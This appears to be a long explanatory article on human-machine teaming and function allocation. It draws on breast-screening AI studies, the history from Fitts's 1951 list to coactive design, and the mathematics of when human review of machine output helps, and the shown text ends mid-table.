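# Human-in-the-loop and human-machine teaming: how the systems are designed and tested, and why full automation is often preferred

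## What human-machine teams are, and what it means to say that adoption lags

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other's work to do a shared task. A pilot and an autopilot can form such a team, as can a radiologist and image-reading software, or a programmer and an AI system that writes code. Designers hope that people and machines will make different mistakes, so that each catches some of what the other misses. Engineers have argued since 1951 about how to divide the work. They can also give the whole task to the machine or leave it with people.

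Mutual dependence distinguishes a team from a person using a tool. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, notes that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of these is a teammate. On this view, an AI system is part of a team only if its work and the person's are interdependent and it can do some of the task by itself. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the team metaphor because he expects it to mislead users about what the machine can do. He prefers words such as "supertools", which make clear that the person is in control. The report keeps the metaphor but concedes that the AI of the time fell well short of what an effective teammate must do. It also says that teammates don't need equal authority.

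### One task, six designs

Screening mammography shows the range of possible designs well, because researchers have tried or simulated almost every division of labour in it. A screening programme takes breast X-rays of women without symptoms, and someone must decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. In European programmes that screen every two years, about one in 200 examinations shows a cancer.

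The oldest design relies on people alone. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a consensus or arbitration step usually follows if they disagree or both find something suspicious, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Programmes in the United States typically use one reader.

In decision support, the machine advises and a person makes the final decision. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) sorted 13 studies, covering about a million examinations in total, by where the software fits in the workflow. In what they call concurrent overlay, the radiologist sees the software's marks and a suspicion score on the screen while reading, but its score does not count as a vote in the decision. Older products only marked a region to look at, while most current ones also grade how suspicious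 it is.

Deferral means that a rule or model decides, case by case, whether the machine or a person answers. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates a version called decision referral. The software gives every examination a score between 0 and 1 for signs of malignancy, and the designers set two thresholds. The software classes examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as positive, and a radiologist reads the rest. Moving the thresholds apart sends more work to people. Some programmes use only the lower threshold. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, which AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports, examinations that the software rated low-risk passed as normal, and the rest went to double reading with AI support. The Swedish MASAI trial does not quite meet this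 definition, because the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read an examination, and at least one read every examination.

In a human-in-the-loop design, the machine cannot complete a decision or action without a person's input or approval. (In machine learning, the phrase often refers instead to people who label data or correct a model during training.) In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software gave a first reading and a radiologist, reading second, made the final decision. The most common arrangement in the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed is also human-in-the-loop. The software replaces one of the two radiologists, and another radiologist or a panel settles any disagreement. This differs only slightly from decision support, where a person also has the last word but the software adds to the radiologist's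 reading instead of producing a complete result for a person to approve.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls this the first certification of its kind. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist, so for the individual woman this is deferral. Supervision happens at the level of the clinic. Vara says a monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection rate, recall rate and equipment, and returns the whole site to full radiologist reading when the figures leave set limits. The company describes this as keeping a human on the loop, but the supervision is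 rather distant. The monitoring can reveal that a site is finding too few cancers, but nobody looks at the individual mammogram on which the software missed one.

In full automation, no person takes part in individual cases. In breast screening, it exists mainly as a benchmark. Four of the 13 studies included an arm in which the software worked alone, but Sossavi and colleagues left those arms out of their pooled analysis because screening is not done that way in clinical practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of literature from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence to justify replacing radiologists does not yet exist. In eye medicine, by contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018. This system checks retinal images for damage from diabetes, with no clinician interpreting the result.

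### Augmentation and synergy

To judge any of the shared designs, a researcher needs three baselines: the score of the person alone (P), the score of the machine alone (M), and the score of both together (T). Human augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than without it:

T > P

Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone:

T > max(P, M)

Synergy is harder to achieve than augmentation, and a system can easily achieve augmentation without it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives all three scores for 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Radiologists without AI classified 571 correctly. With AI support they classified 617, which is augmentation. The software alone classified 625, so there was no synergy. Counting this way treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though few patients would.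 The unaided radiologists missed 61 cancers, the supported radiologists 84 and the software alone 118.

A pair can also fail both tests. In the experiment where software read first and a radiologist then decided, the software alone was right in 74.0% of cases, radiologists alone averaged 84.5%, and the two in sequence reached 80.8%, so the radiologists would have done better without the software's reading. Two radiologists in sequence reached 85.0%, which is arguably the fairer comparison for a European programme. Anyone measuring what the machine added therefore needs to specify whether "the person alone" means one radiologist or two.

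Human-machine teams can achieve synergy, performing better than either people or AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on identifying birds in photographs in which people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and people with the AI were 90% accurate.

The relevant comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is a sensible yardstick. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where full automation is an option, most people implicitly expect the combination to beat both the human and the machine, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, concludes that an experiment must therefore measure all three baselines to demonstrate synergy,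 wherever the task allows it.

Many papers use the word "complementarity" for synergy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the term only for settings where people remain accountable for the final decision, which excludes full automation. It also notes that a person and a machine may settle on an answer, such as a diagnosis, that neither first proposed.

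### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

A person who makes the final decision can err in two ways. One is over-reliance, which means accepting machine output that is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 pilot experiment in which ten mammogram readers looked at 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers (the share they found) was 71% without AI but only 39% with it, because the missing marks falsely reassured them.

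Under-reliance is rejecting machine output that is right. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and a software program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion decided which of the flagged women to recall. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that the discussion led to recall for 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but for only 4.6% of those whom only the software had flagged. Among the women recalled, doctors confirmed cancer in 3.4% of the radiologists' cases and 22% of the software's. Part of that gap could exist because the panel recalled only the women with the most alarming software flags. But the 1,886 software-only flags still led to 19 confirmed cancers, and the 1,858 single-radiologist flags led to nine, so the panel more often dismissed flags from the source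 that led to more confirmed cancers. The size of the panel's under-reliance depends on how many of the about 1,800 women whose software flags it dismissed had cancer after all.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but someone in a hurry may also accept a wrong suggestion for lack of time. The usual example of automation bias is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what they said was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Although they could see the X-ray in every case, very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced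 radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%.

These effects are large, but they come from comparing right suggestions with wrong ones. There was no unaided reading to compare against, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also notes that the system was simulated and cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

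### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that adoption of human-machine teams "lags" implies that organisations are missing out on a benefit. Whether there is a benefit depends on the baselines above. If a combination scores below the machine alone, an organisation that does without it loses nothing on that measure, though it may lose something else, such as a person who can answer for the decision. The phrase can also mean at least three different things: that few systems have a person involved, that few are designed and tested as teams, or that organisations remove the person as soon as they can. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, if a hospital has a radiologist sign every report for twenty years but never tests whether her signature improves anything, only the claim about design and testing is true of it.

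Testing the claim that few systems have a person involved would require a count of systems in use, sorted by design. The result would depend heavily on whether the count was of systems or of decisions. In the mammography studies where software cleared low-risk examinations, the share that no radiologist read ranged from 20% to 70%. At the upper end of that range, a system that includes people makes most of its decisions without them. Usage records from AI companies provide a different kind of count. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, classified samples of its traffic by whether the user delegated a task or worked through it with the model. Of the transcripts from businesses that use Claude through a programming interface, 77% showed automation and 12% showed augmentation, which Anthropic uses to mean collaborative refinement and learning rather than a measured gain in performance.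 In the company's chat application, the split was nearly even.

Such figures would confirm the claim only if no person reviewed the output later, and a transcript of a delegated task doesn't show whether someone did, for example by checking every result in another program. It is just as easy to overstate human involvement, because an official who approves each case in two seconds counts as involved on paper. Records of how long reviewers spend and how often they overrule the machine would help to distinguish real involvement from nominal. The claim is wrong if such records show people examining and sometimes changing a large share of decisions.

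Finding out whether systems are designed and tested as teams requires looking at how they were developed. The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will not outperform its members unless people can understand and predict the machine, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its input, and control it in time. Design records that address these points, together with tests of all three baselines, would count against the claim that adoption lags. Research offers some support for the claim. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three of over 100 experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to each side in advance. That review included only experiments with all three baselines, so it cannot show how rare such experiments are. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro,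 Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), dropped that requirement and gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. Only 171 of those effects, under 9%, came with a score for the AI alone.

For products, what makers submit to regulators and buyers is better evidence than laboratory experiments. Vara's certificate shows why it matters which mode of use was tested. The large German study that the company cites as its foundation tested radiologists who read with AI support. As The Next Web noted, it did not test the mode in which no radiologist reads the examination.

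The claim that organisations remove the person as soon as they can is about motive and change over time, so a single survey cannot test it. A test would have to follow the same task over several years, preferably including a moment when full automation becomes reliable, affordable and lawful. The claim gains support if people then disappear from the work quickly, and loses support if organisations keep them without being obliged to. All three conditions have to hold, because otherwise organisations may have good reason to keep people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that firms rationally choose partial automation when full automation is costly or unreliable, which would keep people in place for as long as those conditions last. Breast screening may soon provide a partial test. European programmes can now buy software that clears normal mammograms without a human reading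 them, but national guidelines decide whether they may use it, and no programme has to.

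## How engineers have divided work between people and machines since 1951

In 1951 the US National Research Council published an 84-page report on the design of a future system for air navigation and traffic control. Its editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts, and his nine co-authors looked for a general way to divide responsibility between people and machines. Choosing which parts of a task go to each is called function allocation. Most later theories of it are attempts to add something that the 1951 answer left out.

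### The Fitts list

That answer was a list of eleven abilities, six in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the time and five in which machines seemed to surpass people. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to general conclusions) and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. The items on memory are now dated. Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better at storing large amounts of information for long periods, and machines at storing it briefly and then erasing it completely.

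Taken literally, Fitts's 1951 list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and give the rest to the operator. Critics objected to comparing people with machines in this way. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that once engineers describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they can replace the person with one. Sidney Dekker and David Woods added in 2002 that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because new automation creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading.

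Practitioners kept using the Fitts list anyway. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, explain this by treating the list as a scientific theory instead of a design method. They judge it by six criteria and find that it meets them all: its assumptions are plausible, it agrees with what psychologists know, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes how engineers have automated things, and it applies to many kinds of task. Its rivals tend to be more precise but much narrower. One uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road to calculate how long a car should wait between messages to its driver.

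This explains the list's popularity better than it justifies using the list. An accurate description of what engineers have done doesn't establish what they should do, and they may have automated routine work first because it was easiest. The claim that the list applies across time has also weakened. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou could still point to pattern perception, inductive reasoning and improvisation as the human part of highly automated systems. AI has since narrowed or removed the human advantage in these abilities on many tasks.

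The 1951 report was also more cautious than the list that made it famous. It advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some skill in flying by hand, and it favored active roles for operators because activity keeps people alert. De Winter and Dodou note that other researchers received the credit for these points decades later.

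### Licklider's symbiosis

Designers using the Fitts list assign each function once, before the work begins, which suits tasks whose steps they can write down in advance. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider considered tasks whose steps nobody can specify beforehand. Computers of the time could solve a problem only after someone had formulated it completely. Licklider wanted them to help people formulate problems through trial and error, with the computer revealing flaws in a person's reasoning during the process.

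His evidence came from 1957, when he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people.

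Licklider's division of roles still looks rather like a Fitts list. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely situations, while computers would turn hypotheses into models, run simulations and plot graphs. The timing differed, because the two would exchange work continually, as colleagues do. He distinguished this symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, which he called "semi-automatic", engineers set out to automate everything but keep people for the functions they cannot automate.

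Licklider was one of the earliest advocates of close human-computer partnership, but he defended it as the best arrangement for a temporary period of unknown length. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider wrote that the 15 "may be 10 or 500."

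### Levels and stages of automation

The 1951 report distinguished four degrees of automation for air traffic control, as de Winter and Dodou point out: fully automatic control, automatic control that a person monitors, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and control by people with help from machines. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) described ten levels for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, from manual control to full automation, because fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time. The table applies these levels, in the shortened form that most later authors use, to an air traffic controller who must separate two aircraft on converging courses.

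| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the controller chooses a new course and radios it to a pilot |
| 2 | Lists all the possible course changes |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one course change |
| 5 | Sends the suggested change to the pilot if the controller approves |
| 6 | Sends it unless the controller vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Sends it, then informs the controller |
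| 8 | Sends it, and informs the controller only on request |
| 9 | Sends it, and informs the controller only if the program selects that option |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the controller |

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, and level 5 puts a human in the loop. At level 6 the controller is on the loop, which is true at level 7 only if the message arrives early enough for the controller to reverse the instruction. Level 10 is full automation. Deferral doesn't correspond to a single level, because a deferral system operates at different levels in different cases.

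Most systems automate some parts of a task more than others, so a single number can't fully describe them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. In the air traffic example, radar could collect the aircraft's positions and software could predict the conflict without the controller's help. The software could then suggest one course change, which is level 4 at the decision stage. If the controller still has to radio the pilot, the action stage remains at level 1. Another system might leave the choice to the controller but transmit it automatically. Both systems are partly automated, but a controller would make quite different mistakes with each.

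The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far, with the effect on human performance as a main criterion. It assumed that automation changes people's work and does not simply take over part of it. Designers also cannot assume that sharing a stage between a person and a computer is a safe compromise. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that, in a simulated control task, performance was worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

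The FAA (2003), the US aviation regulator, included a table of levels of automation in its human factors design standard, alongside rules to keep the user in command and allow manual override. Sheridan had written in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Levels and stages describe what the machine does. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already asked what work automation leaves for people in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

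Her argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them. These designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest. The remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, as in the semi-automatic systems Licklider had described. Designers also make errors, and operators have to deal with the results.

One task left to operators is taking control in an emergency, and automation erodes the skill this requires. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a novice overcorrects and the output swings around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than normal operation.

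Knowledge decays in a similar way when people don't use it. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same knowledge. Operators also need a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who must suddenly take over from a computer doesn't have that time.

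The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

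If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, monitoring it is what Bainbridge calls an "impossible task", even for an operator with perfect attention. The computer considers more variables and works faster than the operator can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the operator disagrees with a decision, they have to rely on the same human judgment that the company considered inadequate when it installed the computer.

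This last step applies most clearly to fast decisions in which the computer has all the information the operator has. A reviewer with more time, or with facts the machine lacks, is in a better position, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. She saw no useful role for the operator in failures that unfold within seconds, as some do in a nuclear reactor. Those failures need a reliable automatic response, she argued, and without one, nobody should build a plant whose failure would have unacceptable consequences.

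Operators may also resist the monitoring role. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connects this to the importance of skill, since operators who control the process keep the ability to take over and the status that comes with it. Those who only monitor have a job that is both very boring and very responsible. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed plant, and the operators may have had other reasons, such as distrust of the computer.

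Her example of computer assistance that made performance worse is also thinly documented. It comes from a 1980 talk by a researcher named Ephrath, who described a study in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their workload. But Ephrath and Young reported in 1981 that, although people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, they did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that assistance is most useful when workload is high. That makes sense if checking a machine takes a roughly fixed amount of effort, because the machine then helps only when it saves more work than the checking adds.

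She also proposed remedies. Operators could control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on simulators. Machines should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even when others would be more efficient. These remedies cost money, which an organisation that automated to save on staff may be reluctant to spend. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

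Later work suggests that good design can reduce the problem. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens writes that he and his co-workers found in 2010 that adding automation to improve routine performance does not inevitably worsen the response to failures, contrary to the conventional view. He thinks intuitive displays may help, as may training people to expect the unexpected and to understand the automation's logic.

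Another response was adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work. In a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions once the operator had one other task waiting, or three if an autopilot was already handling the controls. Raja Parasuraman writes in the same article by Hancock and colleagues that adaptive automation has partly reduced complacency, unbalanced workload and loss of awareness in experiments. It also creates a new problem, because people who don't know which tasks the computer has at any moment can't tell what they are responsible for.

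### Designing for interdependence

By the early 2000s some researchers thought that coordination deserved as much attention as the division of tasks. In 2004 they applied the theory of joint activity to machines. The theory starts from what people need to work together. Participants must agree, at least tacitly, to cooperate and to tell the others if they stop. They must be able to predict one another's actions and to change what another participant is doing when priorities shift, which is called directability. They also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and can rely on when they communicate.

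Machines have difficulty with each of these requirements. An autopilot that compensates for ice on one wing can leave the crew unaware of the ice until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and unprepared. This is a failure of common ground, and Bainbridge had described a similar failure in industry. A warning at a fixed threshold helps only a little, because it tends to come too early or too late. The requirements can also conflict with other design goals, since a machine that adapts more to its user may be harder for the user to predict.

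Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, turned these ideas into a method called coactive design and argued that levels of automation are a poor guide to building teams. They objected partly because the levels do not form a true scale, so their order can be misleading about who has the power. A computer that narrows the options to a few is only at level 3, but if an air traffic controller has no other way of learning what the options were, the computer has already made much of the decision.

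They also argue that autonomy depends on how one defines the task. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition, were fully autonomous at following a set course, but could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Sheridan and Verplank had intended their table for a "single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. Parasuraman and his co-authors had separated the stages, but Johnson and colleagues think this still leaves out how the stages depend on each other.

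Coactive design begins with those dependencies. For each step of a task, the designer writes down what the person needs from the machine and what the machine needs from the person. For example, a controller approving a course change needs to see the proposed change, the reasons for it and the software's confidence level. The software needs the controller's approval and any limits on what it may do. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work cannot continue unless they are met. Others are soft, meaning they aren't strictly necessary but make the work go better, as when a colleague says "I'm running late."

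A designer can use the list to predict what a change will do. Suppose the software no longer waits for the controller's request before it selects a course. On the scale of levels, this is simply more automation. A designer who analyzes the dependencies will also find that the controller has lost a chance to direct the software and can no longer see the options it rejected. The designer might knowingly accept these losses in exchange for speed.

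In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) compare the difference between solo and joint work to playing the same piece of music alone and as a duet. The notes are the same, but duet players must also work to stay together. Johnson and Vera argue that more capable machines need more of this coordination. They cite the US Department of Defense, where investments in autonomy meant to lower operating costs raised them instead. They add that more advanced airliners usually require longer pilot training than their predecessors. Both examples fit their argument, but neither establishes that poor teamwork caused the extra cost, since new and complex equipment can be expensive to run for other reasons.

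Coactive design is useful because it makes designers consider what people and machines each need to know. It is less helpful with the question Fitts asked. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of this type broaden the designer's view but do not say whether to automate a given function, and make few predictions that an experiment could refute. Johnson and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can answer the question without first mapping the dependencies. Their 2011 article supports this with a worked example. It does not compare the performance of systems built with and without the method, which would be the most useful evidence for an organisation deciding whether to pay for such an analysis.

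### Tools or teammates

Some designers accept much of this but reject the idea of a machine teammate. Ben Shneiderman expects the team metaphor to mislead users. He also objects to the levels of automation, because a single scale implies that more automation means less human control. A phone camera is a counterexample, since it sets focus and exposure automatically while the user decides what to photograph and when. Shneiderman argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both automation and human control.

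The National Academies committee replied in 2022 that a teammate need not be human-like. People and animals make good teams, and the committee thought these teams might be a better model for AI than teams of people, because an animal, like an AI system, has different abilities from its handler and specialises in narrow tasks. The word "teammate" also does not imply a loss of control, because a team can give one member authority over another. The committee shared part of Shneiderman's concern, and considered it misleading to give AI systems human-like features that encourage people to see them as human.

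The two sides therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Both want people to keep control and machines to be understandable to their users. They differ mainly on whether research on human teams is a good source of design ideas. The committee thinks it is, and an experiment it describes gives some support. In a simulation, a computer program served as one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate with the others in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what they needed to know, so they had to ask for information, which delayed their work on targets. The human members then adapted to the program's behaviour, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Research on teams treats anticipating others' needs as a basic skill, but a designer who tested only whether the program could do its own job and understand messages would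 have missed the fault.

Shneiderman's side can also cite the experiment, since the crew suffered because the program replaced a teammate without having a teammate's abilities. The committee itself lists as an open question whether models of human or human-animal teams suit teams that include AI.

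## When a person and a machine together can beat the better of the two

The design theories describe what people and machines need to work together, but they do not predict whether a particular pair will outperform its better member. In the most common arrangement, a person reviews a machine's answer. A short calculation shows how good the reviewer has to be.

### The arithmetic of review

Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. The final answer is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. The pair's accuracy is therefore:

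T = a(1 − o) + c(1 − a)

This exceeds a, the accuracy of the machine alone, only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil:

c(1 − a) > o·a

Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, for 90% accuracy. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the 100 errors gains 40 right answers, but if they also overturn 10% of the machine's right answers, they lose 90, and the pair ends with 85% accuracy. To break even, the reviewer can overturn at most 40 of the 900 right answers, or about 4.4%.

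If the machine is 99% accurate, the same reviewer has only ten errors to correct and corrects four. They break even if they also overturn four of the 990 right answers, or about 0.4%. Better machines make synergy harder because they leave fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overturn. Synergy requires c to be more than nine times o when the machine is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times o when it is 99% accurate. It is impossible with a perfect machine, which leaves no errors to correct.

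In practice, c and o may change with the machine. A reviewer who learns that the machine is rarely wrong may intervene less, which lowers both. A very good machine's remaining errors may be obvious to a person, such as when someone uploads the wrong patient's scan, or they may be the cases that everyone finds hard. The formula also weighs all errors equally, so a reviewer who finds a few cancers but raises many false alarms could fail this test and still be worth having.

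### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a more general version of this condition. They compare the person's unaided answer, the machine's answer and the final decision, and assume nothing about how the person reached that decision. If the person never departs from an answer that the machine also gave, synergy requires two things. The person must be right more often than not when the final decision follows the person against the machine, and the machine must be right more often than not when the decision follows the machine against the person. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the first requirement alone determines whether there is synergy.

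People sometimes reject an answer that both they and the machine gave, so Campagner and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption. Of its two inequalities, one is equivalent to c(1 − a) > o·a, and the other is the matching condition for beating the person.

They test the framework on seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts are detailed enough to calculate c and o for every study.

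| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers overturned (o) | Break-even o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
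| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |

All seven studies show augmentation, but only the last three show synergy. Those are also the only three in which the clinicians working alone were more accurate than the machine. The endoscopists in the colorectal study corrected a much smaller share of the machine's errors than the radiologists who read knee scans, but they achieved synergy because they rarely overturned its correct answers.

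In the first four studies, Campagner and colleagues' counts fit under-reliance on the machine better than over-reliance. The clinicians intervened often, and they replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. When a clinician's first answer was wrong and the machine's was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer in 59% to 84% of cases. These clinicians would have scored higher if they had followed the machine more. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest instead that when a machine is clearly better, people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

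The machine's lead was only three or four percentage points in two of the four studies. A strong machine may still discourage clinicians from correcting it, but comparing different tasks and different clinicians cannot establish this. A better test would give the same clinicians a weaker machine and a stronger one. Five of the seven studies used a simulated machine, whose errors may not resemble those of a real product. The two studies that used real software, on colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, both found synergy, although the X-ray result comes from 288 decisions about only 12 images.

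### Why following the more confident side can fail

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule that follows the more confident side is a safe remedy, even if both sides are perfectly calibrated. Calibrated means that when a side gives each of a group of patients a 90% chance of disease, 90% of them have it.

An example built in the same way as their proof shows the difficulty. Of 32 patients, 29 are ill and three are healthy. The doctor recognises two of the ill patients with certainty but cannot tell the other 27 from the three healthy ones, so she gives all 30 a 90% chance of being ill. The machine recognises those 27 with certainty but cannot tell the other two ill patients from the healthy ones, so it gives all five a 40% chance. Both are calibrated. The doctor is more confident than the machine about the three healthy patients,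 so the rule follows her and calls them ill. It gets 29 patients right, as does the doctor alone. The machine alone calls all five patients it gave a 40% chance healthy, and gets 30 right.

If we add another 32 patients for whom the doctor and the machine swap roles, each alone is right about 59 of the 64, but the rule is right about only 58. The doctor's 90% confidence was accurate on average across 30 patients but badly wrong for the three about whom the machine disagreed. Being calibrated overall doesn't ensure that either one's confidence is accurate when the other disagrees.

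The theorem applies to any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. A rule that never does worse than the less accurate side must always follow the same side, except when the other side is completely certain, because a calibrated judge who is certain is always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one side decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. The theorem assumes that both sides are calibrated, but in practice a person can feel certain and be wrong.

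This worst-case result shows that every such rule fails in some case, but not how often, so it cannot be used to predict whether a given hospital's system will work. It also assumes that nobody knows how the two sides' predictions relate to each other. If their errors are independent, or if past records show who tends to be right when they disagree, a rule can do better. If predictions are scored by squared error instead of the number of right answers, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate side. Whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers is an open problem. The theorem also does not cover a reviewer who looks at the facts of the case as well as the two probabilities.

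### Different strengths on different cases

Records of past cases help only if they show some kinds of case on which the person is better and others on which the machine is. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models this by dividing cases into types and giving the person and the algorithm an average error on each. In its example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. They are wrong by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and for each type the doctor gives a weight of 75% to whichever grade is more accurate on average, their own or the algorithm's.

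| | Doctor's error, type 1 / type 2 | Algorithm's error, type 1 / type 2 | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|
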